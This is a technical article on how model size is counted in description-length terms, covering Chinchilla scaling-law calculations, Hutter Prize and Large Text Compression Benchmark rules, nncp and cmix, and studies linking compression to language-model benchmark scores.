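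The experiments used small transformers that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. On expressions no longer than those in training, the recursive and ordinary models both got at least 99.6% right. When the written-out solution was 25% to 50% longer than the training limit, the recursive model got 99.3% right and the ordinary one 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, the recursive model got 76.4% right and the ordinary one 9.7%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

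The researchers planted shortcuts in the training data to find out what the ordinary model had learned. In one test, an intermediate result always equalled the final answer. Both models got every answer right on similar data. After the researchers broke the link, the ordinary model got only 7% right and copied the intermediate result in the other 93% of cases. The recursive model, which couldn't see that result when giving its final answer, got 87% right.

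Hiding the rest of the text works here because the designers know which part each answer depends on. The guarantee for recursive models also covers only subproblems that occurred in training, though these can appear inside a different task.

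## Do larger models look better or worse under each way of counting?

Larger models predict text better, but they also have more weights to describe. Whether the improvement is worth the extra description depends on how the weights are counted, and a scaling law makes it possible to compare the counts with one formula. DeepMind's Chinchilla study trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and summarised the results as

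loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large both become. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data.

The constants in the original study were inaccurate, partly because the fitting program stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the results from the colours of the points in a published graph, dropped five outliers and fitted the law again. With loss measured in nats per token, they got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these constants, compute-optimal training takes about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla 70B, whereas the original constants imply about 70 tokens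 per weight.

For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075 nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts them to 2.622, 0.118 and 0.108 bits, which add up to a loss of 2.848 bits per token. If the receiver already has the model, this loss is the whole count, and a larger model is always better because the second term shrinks as N grows. A tenfold increase in N divides that term by 2.2.

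### Charging for every stored weight

Now suppose the sender trains a model once through the corpus, sends the weights at b₀ bits each, and then sends the corpus encoded with them. After a single pass, a model predicts its training text about as well as new text, so the law applies to both. With E, A and B converted to bits,

total(N) = D × (E + A/N^a + B/D^b) + b₀N

One more weight adds b₀ bits. It also shortens the encoded text by aAD/N^(1+a) bits, which is the slope of the second term multiplied by D. This saving shrinks as N grows, so the total is shortest where the two are equal:

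b₀ = aAD/N^(1+a)

N* = (aAD/b₀)^(1/(1+a))

The exponent 1/(1+a) is 0.74, so with ten times as much text, the best number of weights is only about 5.5 times as large. Delétang and colleagues also found that the best size for small networks rose with the size of the file.

For 1.4 trillion tokens and 16 bits per weight, the best model size, N*, is 7.7 billion weights, about a ninth the size of Chinchilla 70B. It rises to 22 billion at four bits per weight and 60 billion at one bit. 70 billion weights would be the best size only if each took up no more than 0.82 bits.

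Compute-optimal training increases N in proportion to D, so N eventually exceeds N* at any fixed b₀. At 20 tokens per weight, this happens at about 14 million weights if each weight takes 16 bits, which is smaller than any model in the Chinchilla study, and at about 730 million if each takes four bits. Developers go past N* because they are minimising the loss for a given amount of training computation, without counting the size of the stored file.

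The number of bits counted per weight might fall as models grow. Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models tolerate coarser rounding, although the effect was small with the quantisation method they used. For N* to grow as fast as the data, b₀ would have to halve roughly every time model size increased sevenfold.

### Charging for the course of training

If the law also described the loss during a single run, the next token in a prequential code would take E + A/N^a + B/u^b bits after u tokens of training. The first two terms are constant, and the sum of B/u^b from the start to D is approximately the integral of B u^(−b), which is B D^(1−b)/(1−b). The total is therefore

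total(N) = D × (E + A/N^a) + B D^(1−b)/(1−b)

N appears only in A/N^a, so the total falls as N grows, and there is no best size.

Subtracting the code length of the corpus under the final model gives the model's share, or regret. The final model encodes the corpus in D × (E + A/N^a) + B D^(1−b) bits, so all terms with N cancel:

model's share = B D^(1−b) × [1/(1−b) − 1] = B D^(1−b) × b/(1−b)

Finzi and colleagues derive the same expression in their work on epiplexity. The expression depends on how much text the model was trained on, but not on how many weights it has.

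For 1.4 trillion tokens, B/D^b is 0.108 bits and b/(1−b) is 0.577, so the model's share is 0.0626 bits per token, or 88 billion bits (10.9 GB) in total. Spread over 70 billion weights, that is 1.25 bits per weight, compared with the 16 bits used to store each one.

The table applies both counts to the same corpus, with 16 bits per weight in the two-part code.

| Weights | Text under the final model | Stored weights | Two-part total | Prequential total |
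|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 567.9 GB | 2.0 GB | 569.9 GB | 578.9 GB |
| 7.7 billion | 522.1 GB | 15.4 GB | 537.5 GB | 533.1 GB |
| 70 billion | 498.3 GB | 140.0 GB | 638.3 GB | 509.3 GB |
| 700 billion | 487.0 GB | 1,400.0 GB | 1,887.0 GB | 498.0 GB |

Increasing the model from 7.7 to 70 billion weights makes the two-part code 101 GB longer and the prequential code 24 GB shorter. Further growth shortens the prequential code by less and less, and even with an infinitely large model it would still be 489 GB long.

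The model's share can be larger than the information in the model. In the row for one billion weights, the formula still gives a share of 10.9 GB, or 88 bits per weight, but the stored weights describe the model completely in 2 GB. The formula must overestimate how much the model contains whenever it has fewer than about 5.5 billion weights. It measures how many extra bits the sender used while the model was learning, and a small model can't retain all of them.

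### Where the law is unreliable

DeepMind fitted the law to the final losses of separate runs, not to the losses during a single run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss. A run of 1.4 trillion tokens still has a high learning rate after 100 billion, so its loss at that point is higher than if it had been planned to end there. An average difference of 0.05 bits per token would add 70 billion bits to the prequential code, raising the model's share from 1.25 to 2.25 bits per weight.

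The law also fails early in training. It predicts an infinite loss at u = 0 and a loss worse than random guessing for roughly the first three million tokens. These tokens contribute less than a thousandth of the model's share, so the error hardly matters. The five outliers in the refit are a more serious problem. They were the runs with the fewest tokens per weight, all below 0.4, and some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of runs with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues don't know why. A model with 70 billion weights stays below that ratio for its first 28 billion tokens, which supply about 19% of its share in the formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also excludes the Chinchilla runs with the least data when fitting its law, because the losses of those runs don't yet follow a power law.

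At the other end, about a fifth of the share comes from tokens beyond the 500 billion in the longest runs. The standard error of B is more than half its value, but this matters less than one might expect because errors in B and b largely offset each other. Even the original Chinchilla constants give 1.6 bits per weight.

The conclusion that the share doesn't depend on N follows from the law's form, which has separate terms for size and data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the two interact and finds that it mostly extrapolates better than the Chinchilla form. On one large set of runs, its error was 0.47 versus 1.48 for the Chinchilla form when predicting larger models, and 0.88 versus 1.98 when predicting longer training. If size and data interact, the share can rise or fall with model size for the same number of tokens.

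The Pythia models allow a direct comparison across sizes because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. Their intermediate versions are also public. The table gives their raw compression rates for the first 4 MB of the Wikipedia test file, split into chunks of 2,048 bytes. One training step covers about two million tokens.

| Weights | After 1,000 steps | After 8,000 steps | After 143,000 steps | Break-even with the next smaller model |
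|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 22.3% | 17.6% | 17.5% | |
| 160 million | 21.8% | 15.9% | 15.0% | 7 GB |
| 410 million | 22.3% | 14.8% | 12.8% | 23 GB |
| 1 billion | 20.7% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 150 GB |
| 1.4 billion | 20.7% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 160 GB |

The gap between the smallest and largest models grows from 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps to 6.0 at the end of training. If size and data contributed separate terms, the gap would stay the same. The widening gap means that the largest model's loss falls further during the run, which suggests a larger regret. This evidence is indirect, because the rates are for a sample of Wikipedia and the regret depends on the losses on the training text.

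The last column uses the final rates and 16 bits per weight. The largest model compresses any amount of text best if the weights are not counted. When they are, each step up in size needs more text before the bits saved by better prediction offset the bits added by the weights, as the formula for N* implies.

Larger models have a less consistent advantage on other kinds of data. The final models compress image patches to between 51.3% and 43.6% of their original size and speech to between 46.6% and 38.4%, but the model with 410 million weights already achieves most of the improvement. After 8,000 training steps, that model did worse on images than either smaller model. The smallest model also got worse on images late in training, going from 49.2% after 32,000 steps to 51.3% at the end. So even when the model's own size isn't counted, the law's prediction that more weights and more training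 always help is reliable only for data like the training data.

### The model's share in real training runs

Finzi and colleagues measured the regret of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using the version of each that had trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The results fit

model's share ≈ 600,000 × N^0.5 bits

with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent. Doubling the size of the model and the amount of data therefore increases the share by only about 40%. The Chinchilla law predicts an increase of 55%, because the share grows as D^0.63.

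The Pythia formula, extended to 70 billion weights, gives 2.3 bits per weight, nearly twice the 1.25 from the Chinchilla law. A high learning rate during most of the run could produce a difference of about this size, though the Pythia models were also trained on different text. The gap is larger at a billion weights, where the Pythia formula gives 19 bits per weight and the Chinchilla law gives 5.9.

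For most of the measured models, the regret took more bits than storing the weights at four bits each, so a plain quantised file was the shorter description. The fitted curve falls below four bits per weight only at about 20 to 30 billion weights, beyond the largest Pythia model, so the case for the prequential estimate depends on extrapolation.

The requential code is much shorter. Qiu and colleagues found that it takes roughly one bit per weight for compute-optimal models of up to a billion weights. At a billion weights, the Chinchilla law's estimate is about six times as long, in line with the usual difference between the two methods. The law's figure of 1.25 bits per weight is for a model at least 70 times larger, so it and the requential figure aren't directly comparable.

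### More weights, shorter descriptions

Qiu and colleagues also varied the size of the model to see how many bits it takes to reach a given loss. For English text split into characters and for small images, they used models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights and 5 billion real training tokens. For web text, they used up to a billion weights and 20 billion tokens.

Larger models had a lower loss at any given code length. They also needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of the smallest model shown, even though they had up to about 100 times as many weights. The codes of the largest models used well under one bit per weight, which a quantisation method that stores every weight separately can't achieve.

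The Chinchilla law suggests that this is because a larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens, so it has had less text to absorb. A model with 7.7 billion weights has a loss of 2.98 bits per token after 1.4 trillion tokens, when its share is 10.9 GB by the formula. A model with 70 billion weights reaches the same loss after about 150 billion tokens, when its share is 2.7 GB. Counting 16 bits per weight reverses the order, giving 15 GB for the smaller model and 140 GB for the larger.

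In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained ensembles of one, two, four and eight models on web text. Each member had 77 million weights, and the ensemble's prediction was the average of its members' predictions. The members started from different random weights but shared one teacher and trained on the same generated text, so one message was enough to rebuild them all. Averaging cancels some of the members' errors, which brings the ensemble closer to the teacher, so each batch takes fewer bits to specify. Larger ensembles needed fewer bits to reach a single model's final loss, even though an ensemble of eight has eight times as many weights.

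These results don't isolate the effect of size, because running a larger model or ensemble takes more computation for each token. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this extra computation partly explains the shorter codes. They suggest that small models might also have shorter codes if the sender and receiver used a larger model to encode their training data. But a larger model doesn't always need more computation in total. In the example from the Chinchilla law, both models take about 6.4 × 10²² operations to reach the same loss, because the larger one trains on about a ninth as many tokens.

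With 20 training tokens per weight, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size for web text and images. This fit covers only the five largest models on each dataset. If the trend continued indefinitely, the model's description would become negligible in size compared with its training data, and the guaranteed generalisation gap would become negligible too.

For a fixed amount of training data, a large enough model should in theory have almost the same code length as one ten times its size. With suitable settings, a network's behaviour during training approaches a limit as the network gets wider and deeper. Finzi and colleagues point out that the losses and KL divergences that determine these code lengths should then approach limits too.

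### Size under a limit on computation

If the prequential total always falls as the number of weights N grows, the best model is the largest one the receiver has time to decode with. Decoding D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so a receiver limited to 10²⁴ operations can use a model of at most about 119 billion weights for the 1.4-trillion-token corpus.

Finzi and colleagues analyse a more flexible arrangement, where the model may train on fewer tokens than it encodes. With little computing time, the best strategy is to train on a small sample and use most of the time to encode the rest of the corpus. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the model's share then grows as the computing budget to the power 0.19, while the part of the loss above E falls only as the budget to the power −0.07. With unlimited time, the best training set is as large as the corpus, all further computation goes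 into a larger N, and the model's share approaches the value given by the formula above.

They also applied published scaling laws for language, images and video to a trillion tokens of each, with a limit of 10²⁵ operations. The model's share was largest for language and smallest for images. Using learned tokens for small image regions, instead of one token per pixel, increased the share considerably. A slowly falling loss curve gives a large share, so these comparisons depend heavily on the fitted exponent b and are affected by the law's weaknesses early in training.

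### Deriving the law from description length

All these calculations take the scaling law as given. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to explain it with a two-part code. They start from the Kolmogorov structure function, which gives the length of the shortest code for the data when the model's description can be no longer than a given limit. Its graph is an ideal scaling curve that no real family of models can beat.

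To get a formula, they assume that each sentence expresses a fact using a fixed set of grammatical patterns. Some facts are much more common than others, and new ones keep appearing as the corpus grows. The i-th most common fact has probability proportional to i^(−1/α), where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the tenth most common fact appears a hundredth as often as the most common one.

If each fact takes about the same number of bits to store, a model with room for C bits does best to store the most common ones, and its loss is higher whenever one of the others comes up. The total probability of the others is proportional to C^(1−1/α), so the extra loss is a power law in the model's size. Pan and colleagues prove that the exponent stays the same if the model can divide its capacity among the facts optimally.

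The same assumptions explain why a two-part code has a best size. In a corpus of D sentences, the i-th most common fact appears about D × i^(−1/α) times, and storing it shortens the total code only if it appears often enough to save more bits than it takes up. This is true for roughly the D^α most common facts. In the notation of the scaling law, α is 1/(1+a), so this number grows with D in the same way as N*.

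For limited data, they prove that the extra loss from unfamiliar facts falls at least as fast as 1/D^(1−α), apart from logarithmic factors, while the extra loss from grammar falls roughly as 1/D. Models should therefore learn grammar first, then facts from most to least frequent. The fitted value a = 0.348 corresponds to α = 0.74, so the theory predicts a data exponent of at least 0.26. The fitted b of 0.366 is consistent with that, but this is a weak test because any exponent of 0.26 or more would pass.

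In experiments on artificial facts about people, small models learned only the common facts and made up answers about the rare ones, even after many repetitions. Larger models learned the rarer facts too. When the frequencies followed a power law, so did the loss. When all people were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a certain size, then fell sharply and levelled off. Smooth scaling therefore seems to depend on the data as well as on the models.

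The theory measures size in bits of description, whereas scaling laws count weights. The two are interchangeable only if each weight holds the same number of useful bits at every model size. The requential experiments suggest that this number falls as compute-optimal models grow, so the measured exponent a may differ from the one in the theory.

*Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a broader account based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity. It treats larger training runs and more computation when answering as two ways to let a program run for more steps and so get closer to the shortest description. This explains why both should help, but the account is harder to test against measured exponents than the theory of Pan and colleagues, because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed.

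### Which statements depend on the count

| Statement | Model already known | 16 bits per weight | Prequential code | Requential code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a fixed corpus, a larger model gives a shorter total | Yes | Only up to N* | Yes | Yes, in the experiments |
| At a given loss, a larger model has a shorter description | Not counted | No | Yes, by the Chinchilla law | Yes, in the experiments |
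| In compute-optimal training, a larger model has a shorter description per training token | Not counted | No, always 0.8 bits | Yes | Yes, in the experiments |

In the requential column, the total is the model's code plus the corpus encoded with that model. The third row shows whether the model's description eventually becomes negligible. At 16 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the description takes 0.8 bits per token at every model size.

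Under all four counts, returns diminish as models grow, because each tenfold increase in N removes a little over half of the remaining loss from limited size and leaves E unchanged. More data also never make a smaller model preferable under any of the counts. In a two-part code, more data raise the best size. Under the other counts, a larger model was already preferable, provided the receiver has enough time to run it and, for the prequential and requential codes, to train it.

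## How do compression contests count the program?

Two contests count the program's size when ranking compressors on a single file, enwik9. It is the first billion bytes of an XML copy of English Wikipedia from 3 March 2006. About three-quarters of it is clean text, and the rest is tables, links and markup. The Hutter Prize started in 2006 with the first 100 MB of the file. In 2020, Marcus Hutter extended it to the full gigabyte and raised the nominal prize fund to €500,000. Matt Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark, also from 2006, has no prize money and looser rules.

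### The prize's formula

An entrant submits a compressor called comp9.exe. When it receives enwik9, it must produce archive9.exe, a program that recreates the file exactly when someone runs it without any input. The Hutter Prize rules define the total size as

S := length(comp9.exe/zip)+length(archive9.exe)

The archive contains the decompressor as well as the compressed text, so S covers the compressor, the decompressor and the text. An entrant may also submit the decompressor separately. The formula is then

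S := length(comp9a.exe/zip)+2×length(decomp9.exe/zip)+length(archive9.bhm)

and the factor of two drops to one if the same program compresses and decompresses. The programs may not read any other files or use a network.

The Hutter Prize counts the compressor's size even though the receiver never needs the compressor. Hutter explains on the prize's question-and-answer page that the compressor does the learning, which he wants to reward along with prediction. He also wants entrants to show that their method can produce the archive within the resource limits. With only a time limit, someone could make the archive on a supercomputer and then submit a "compressor" that ignores enwik9 and prints the finished archive. Because the compressor's size counts, this trick would roughly double the total.

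The factor of two prevents a similar trick. Without it, an entrant could hide the whole compressed text in the decompressor and submit a tiny compressor that outputs an empty archive. The total would be about the same as for an honest entry, even though the compressor wouldn't work. The factor also makes a word list used by both programs count two or three times. Hutter advises entrants to write a short program that builds such a list from enwik9 instead of including it.

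### Limits on time, memory and hardware

Each program must finish within 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on the speed test Geekbench 5. On the prize's test laptop, which has a single-core score of about 1,427, the limit is 49 hours. The programs may use up to 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of temporary disk space, but not a graphics processor (GPU).

Hutter wants to reward new algorithms, and more computing power improves compression even when the algorithm stays the same. He also wants people with ordinary computers to take part. If 5,000 participants each spent €100 on extra memory, their total spending would equal the nominal prize fund. One of the most successful early contestants had to cycle for about 20 minutes to reach a computer with 512 MB of memory, and usually tested on a 5 MB piece of the file.

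He excludes GPUs because they favour algorithms that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which could make other ideas, such as networks with few connections, look worse than they are. He also considered adding a time penalty to the score, but under Levin's rule a program that runs for 30 days would be penalised only 21 bits more than one that runs for a second.

### The record

In April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page listed fx2-cmix, by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, as the record holder. Its compressor has 441,463 bytes and its archive 110,351,665, for a total of 110,793,128. The award is

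€500,000 × (L − S) ÷ L

where L is the previous record, in this case 112,578,322 bytes. The improvement was 1.59%, which earned Orav and Knoll €7,950. With theirs, the awards listed on the page since 2006 add up to €37,895. An entry has to improve the record by at least 1% to win, so the next one must have fewer than 109,685,197 bytes. The record fell by 5% between the 2019 baseline and 2024, close to the 1% a year that Hutter considers realistic.

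*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of small models and adjusts them as it reads the text. It reduces words to their stems and leaves conjunctions and articles out of some of the word histories it uses for prediction. The program took 65 hours to decompress the file on a computer where the limit was 68 hours.

The compressor also rearranges the Wikipedia articles so that similar ones are close together. To find a good order, Orav and Knoll used voyage-large-2-instruct, a neural network that represents each article as 1,024 numbers. They reduced these to one number per article, sorted and grouped the articles by it, and made some changes by hand. The network isn't part of the entry, so its size doesn't count. Entrants can therefore use a large outside model to prepare a program, as long as what they take from it fits into few bytes.

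### The benchmark without time limits

Mahoney, in *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, adds the compressed size of enwik9 to the size of a zip file containing the decompressor. The compressor doesn't count separately, so fx2-cmix has a total of 110,351,665 bytes here, 441,463 fewer than in the prize. There are no limits on time, memory or disk space, according to Mahoney (2006), in *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark*, though the hardware must be publicly available and not built for the contest. These were the top five on 25 March 2026:

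| Program | Compressed text, bytes | Decompressor, bytes | Total, bytes | Time to decompress | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | 106,632,363 | 628,955 | 107,261,318 | 2.8 days | GPU |
| cmix v21 | 107,963,380 | 281,387 | 108,244,767 | 7.4 days | CPU |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | included | 110,351,665 | 3.1 days | CPU |
| jax-compress | 113,393,442 | 60,872 | 113,454,314 | 1.3 days | TPU |
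| tensorflow-compress v4 | 113,542,413 | 55,283 | 113,597,696 | 3.4 days | GPU |

The times come from different computers. A TPU is Google's processor for neural networks. Mahoney's own table gives a total of 113,393,442 for jax-compress. That total leaves out the decompressor, but adding it doesn't change the ranking. Knoll released jax-compress in March 2026, and it is the only new program in the top five since cmix v21 in September 2024.

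The first two programs would beat the prize record if the prize's computing limits didn't exclude them. The prize's formula would count nncp's program once for compression and once for decompression, giving a total of about 107.9 million bytes. That is 2.6% below the record and would be worth about €13,000, but nncp needs a GPU to run at a practical speed. Cmix runs on an ordinary processor but needs about 31 GB of memory and a week each to compress and decompress.

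### A neural network with no stored weights

Nncp can lead a contest that counts the program because it uses a prequential code, so its program contains only an untrained network. The programmer Fabrice Bellard described the first version in *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (2019).

The compressor's and decompressor's networks must stay identical through days of training. For the first version, Bellard wrote his own mathematical library, which gives the same results on every processor. Version 2 used PyTorch, a standard library, which guaranteed identical results only if the compressor and decompressor used exactly the same hardware and software versions. The benchmark doesn't count such requirements as part of the program.

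Bellard (2021), in *NNCP v2*, also had the network retrain on text it had already processed, which adds nothing to the compressed file. After every 500,000 symbols, it trained again on the last 10 million, which amounts to about 20 passes through the data.

The larger version 2 network had 187 million weights, and Mahoney gives 199 million for version 3. If version 3.2 is the same size, the score would change as follows if the weights had to be stored too:

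| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Total with the weights | Place among 215 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stored | 0 | 107 MB | 1st |
| 1 | 25 MB | 132 MB | 14th |
| 4 | 100 MB | 207 MB | 89th |
| 8 | 199 MB | 306 MB | 146th |
| 16 | 398 MB | 505 MB | 195th |

If nncp stored its weights at 16 bits each, it would do worse than gzip, whose total is 323 MB. This calculation slightly overstates nncp's total, because a trained network would encode the text in fewer bits than one that is still learning, but the weights alone would exceed gzip's total. If its compressed file stayed the same size, nncp could use only about an eighth of a bit per weight and stay ahead of fx2-cmix.

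The program's size does affect nncp's score, though much less. Between versions 3.1 and 3.2, the compressed text shrank by 1.75 MB, but the decompressor grew by 427 KB, which cancelled about a quarter of the gain.

Bellard also wrote *ts_zip*, which instead uses an already trained language model with 169 million weights, stored at eight bits each. The model has fewer weights than nncp's, but they take up 169 MB, so ts_zip could not win either contest even if it compressed enwik9 to nothing.

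### A few kilobytes of trained weights

Stored weights can still be worthwhile if there are few enough of them. *cmix-obias*, a 2026 submission to the prize, builds on fx2-cmix and adds a small network that corrects its predictions. Its author trained this network in advance and included the weights in the program. They take up 23,002 bytes, or about 11,500 weights at 16 bits each.

The compressor and the self-extracting archive both need these weights, so they add up to 46 KB to the total. Including them reduces the total only if they shorten the compressed text by more than they add, which is about 32 bits per weight. The submission also has a larger network that learns during compression. To make time for it, the author sped up the rest of the program by 76%.

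A thousand times as many trained weights would add about 46 MB to the archive, over 40% of the current record. The weights of a larger network that learns from the file take no space in the archive, but training them takes processor time, which the contest limits.

### A size cap and hidden files

The prize allows programs that work only on enwik9. In *The Hutter Prize*, slides for a January 2026 talk, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the file, although the older PAQ8 compressors don't seem to be. Hutter accepts that the best programs may be somewhat tuned to the file, but expects the main progress to come from programs that learn rules from the text, since these would also work on other text. Counting the program limits how much of enwik9 an entrant can store in it, but doesn't test whether the program works on anything else.

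A 2026 contest at the University of Aveiro in Portugal used hidden files for this purpose. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) reports on 117 valid compressors. Contestants could test their programs on eight public files, and the organisers then added eight hidden ones of similar kinds, including protein sequences, source code, Wikipedia text and telescope images. Programs could use up to 8 GB of memory, and the decompressor was limited to 1 MB.

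Below that cap, the decompressor's size didn't affect the score, so an entrant could have added 900 KB of stored knowledge without penalty. Across all 16 files, the best submission, xEnc3, produced 21,200,660 bytes, compared with 21,359,591 for the established compressor paq8px. The difference is only 159 KB, so counting the decompressors could have reversed the order. xEnc3 was clearly faster, taking 15 minutes compared with more than four hours for paq8px.

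One public file, D, contained pseudorandom numbers that ordinary compressors could not shorten. The team that entered G7-V10 identified the generator that had produced them. Their compressor tries every seed from 0 to 65,535, and if one reproduces the whole file, it stores only the generator's name, the seed and the file's length. This reduced file D to 14 bytes.

The method failed on file L, a hidden file of the same kind made with a different seed, presumably one outside that range. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore consider the result on file D specific to that file, although it helped G7-V10 rank highly overall.

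Counting the program would not have prevented this. The code for the generator and the search is short, so file D does have a very short description. The entrants' discovery didn't help with the hidden file, which was of the same kind, and a score on file D alone could not have revealed that.

### Gwern's criticism and Hutter's defence

Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* praises the prize's protection against memorisation but argues that it tests models at the wrong scale. Suppose one model is 1 TB larger than another and saves 0.01 bits for every byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the larger model needs 800 TB of text to make up for its size. On the prize's one gigabyte of text, even a model that predicted everything perfectly would have to be smaller than about 110 MB to beat the record, which is enough for about 55 million weights at 16 bits each.

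Gwern also argues that after 20 years the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI, apart from making its test files popular with researchers. He sees nncp's success in Mahoney's benchmark as an example of what happens when the rules are relaxed. The benchmark relaxes the limits on computing that keep nncp out of the prize, but it still counts the program. Counting the program excludes a different kind of model, one that has learned from far more than a gigabyte of text, because its weights have to be included in the total size.

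Hutter acknowledges that counting the decompressor rules out many of the best neural networks. He suggests training them during compression or using a larger collection of text. He doesn't want to give entrants a free database of background knowledge, because Wikipedia should already contain enough for a good program to learn from. If it doesn't, he would conclude that enwik9 is too small a sample of human knowledge and that the contest needs a larger one.

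Gwern would stop counting the program and instead test entrants on text written after they submit. Entrants could train on any existing text before submitting a finished system. The organisers would run it, perhaps every month, with a fixed amount of computing for making predictions. It would have to predict the edits people had made to Wikipedia articles since the submission, after the organisers had filtered out vandalism.

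Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions. If the champion needed 1,000,000 bits for a month's changes and a new system needed 990,000, the new system would score 10,000. A system that only copied the champion would score zero. The champion could be a combination of several recent systems. Gwern also suggests a bonus for correct predictions that no rival made.

Hutter objects to hidden test sets in general because the organisers can never be sure that the text hasn't leaked, and a huge network may have trained on the public source it came from. The test text may also closely resemble text that the network has already seen. Using text written after submission rules out earlier leaks. It only partly solves the problem of similar text, because editors may add passages from older books or websites that a large model has memorised.

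The proposal also limits the computing used for prediction but not for training. This would favour entrants who can afford the largest training runs, an advantage Hutter's limits are meant to prevent. Gwern replies that scale would help less than usual, because a larger model would score only by correcting errors that the champion still makes.

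## Should a measure of capability charge for the model's size?

Compression contests count the program's size so that entrants can't store the test file in the program. A test of capability can prevent this by using text that people wrote after the model's training ended. Several groups now rank language models by how well they compress new text, without counting the size of the weights.

### Compression and benchmark scores

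The best-known evidence for such rankings is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 31 public language models. All were base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't been trained further to follow instructions. In each of three areas, the paper measured the models' bits per character on recent text and their average score on related benchmarks.

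| Area | Text | Period | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | 131 million characters of web pages | September to October 2023 | Five, including TriviaQA and MMLU |
| Programming | 98 million characters from GitHub, mainly Python | June to September 2023 | Three, including HumanEval |
| Mathematics | 101 million characters of research papers | September to October 2023 | Four, including GSM8K |

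The correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93 across all three areas and about −0.95 within each. It is negative because better models need fewer bits. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, and rewording the prompts can shift a score by nearly as much. The models came from different organisations and differed in architecture, tokeniser and training data.

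Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a strict count would include the weights, but argue that their share becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text. Their collections of text are far too small for that. On the web pages, counting the weights would add 855 bits per character for a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, and 8,550 for one with 70 billion. The models' predictions differ by only a fraction of a bit per character, so the total would rank the models by size, smallest first. Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks, so counting the weights would reverse the relation between compression and benchmark scores.

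The relation also depends on choosing suitable text. It was much weaker when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because the models assigned suspiciously high probabilities to benchmark questions, including test questions, and had probably been trained on them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removes models that scored well above the fitted line.

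### Tests on newer models

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with newer models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, and at first found no clear correlation. They suspected that the benchmark scores were unreliable, because some base models returned empty answers or placeholders, while others had instruction data in their pretraining. They therefore trained every model briefly on 4,995 correctly formatted examples, until at most about 1% of its answers were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on a Python benchmark fell from 136 to one.

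With this correction, the logarithm of the average score on a wider set of benchmarks had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character on code from GitHub projects started between May and November 2024. Under this relationship, each equal saving in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so it adds more points for a strong model than for a weak one. This can't continue indefinitely, because no model can score above 100%. The fit was worse for individual tasks than for the average, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python.

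*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models on 7,000 pieces of text from July 2026. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original for seven of the models.

| Model | Weights, billions | English fiction | Non-English encyclopedias | Mathematics papers | Python code | Average of 14 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 | 9.17 | 6.09 | 5.98 | 4.15 | 6.00 |
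| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.7 | 9.73 | 7.49 | 5.78 | 4.24 | 6.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25.8 | 9.52 | 6.41 | 6.22 | 4.38 | 6.26 |
| RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 13.3 | 9.30 | 6.87 | 6.13 | 4.42 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.15 | 8.24 | 6.06 | 4.51 | 6.59 |
| RWKV7-G1J-2.9B | 2.9 | 10.02 | 8.05 | 6.96 | 5.21 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8 | 12.52 | 11.47 | 7.81 | 6.27 | 8.62 |

Models that compressed technical text better also tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning, so the relation still holds in some form for models of 2026. But results on a multiple-choice exam don't show that compression predicts how well a model carries out long tasks with tools.

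The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B have almost the same average, but Qwen is better on mathematics papers and Gemma on non-English encyclopedias. The RWKV model with 2.9 billion weights compresses English fiction better than Qwen3.5 with 9 billion, but does much worse on mathematics and code.

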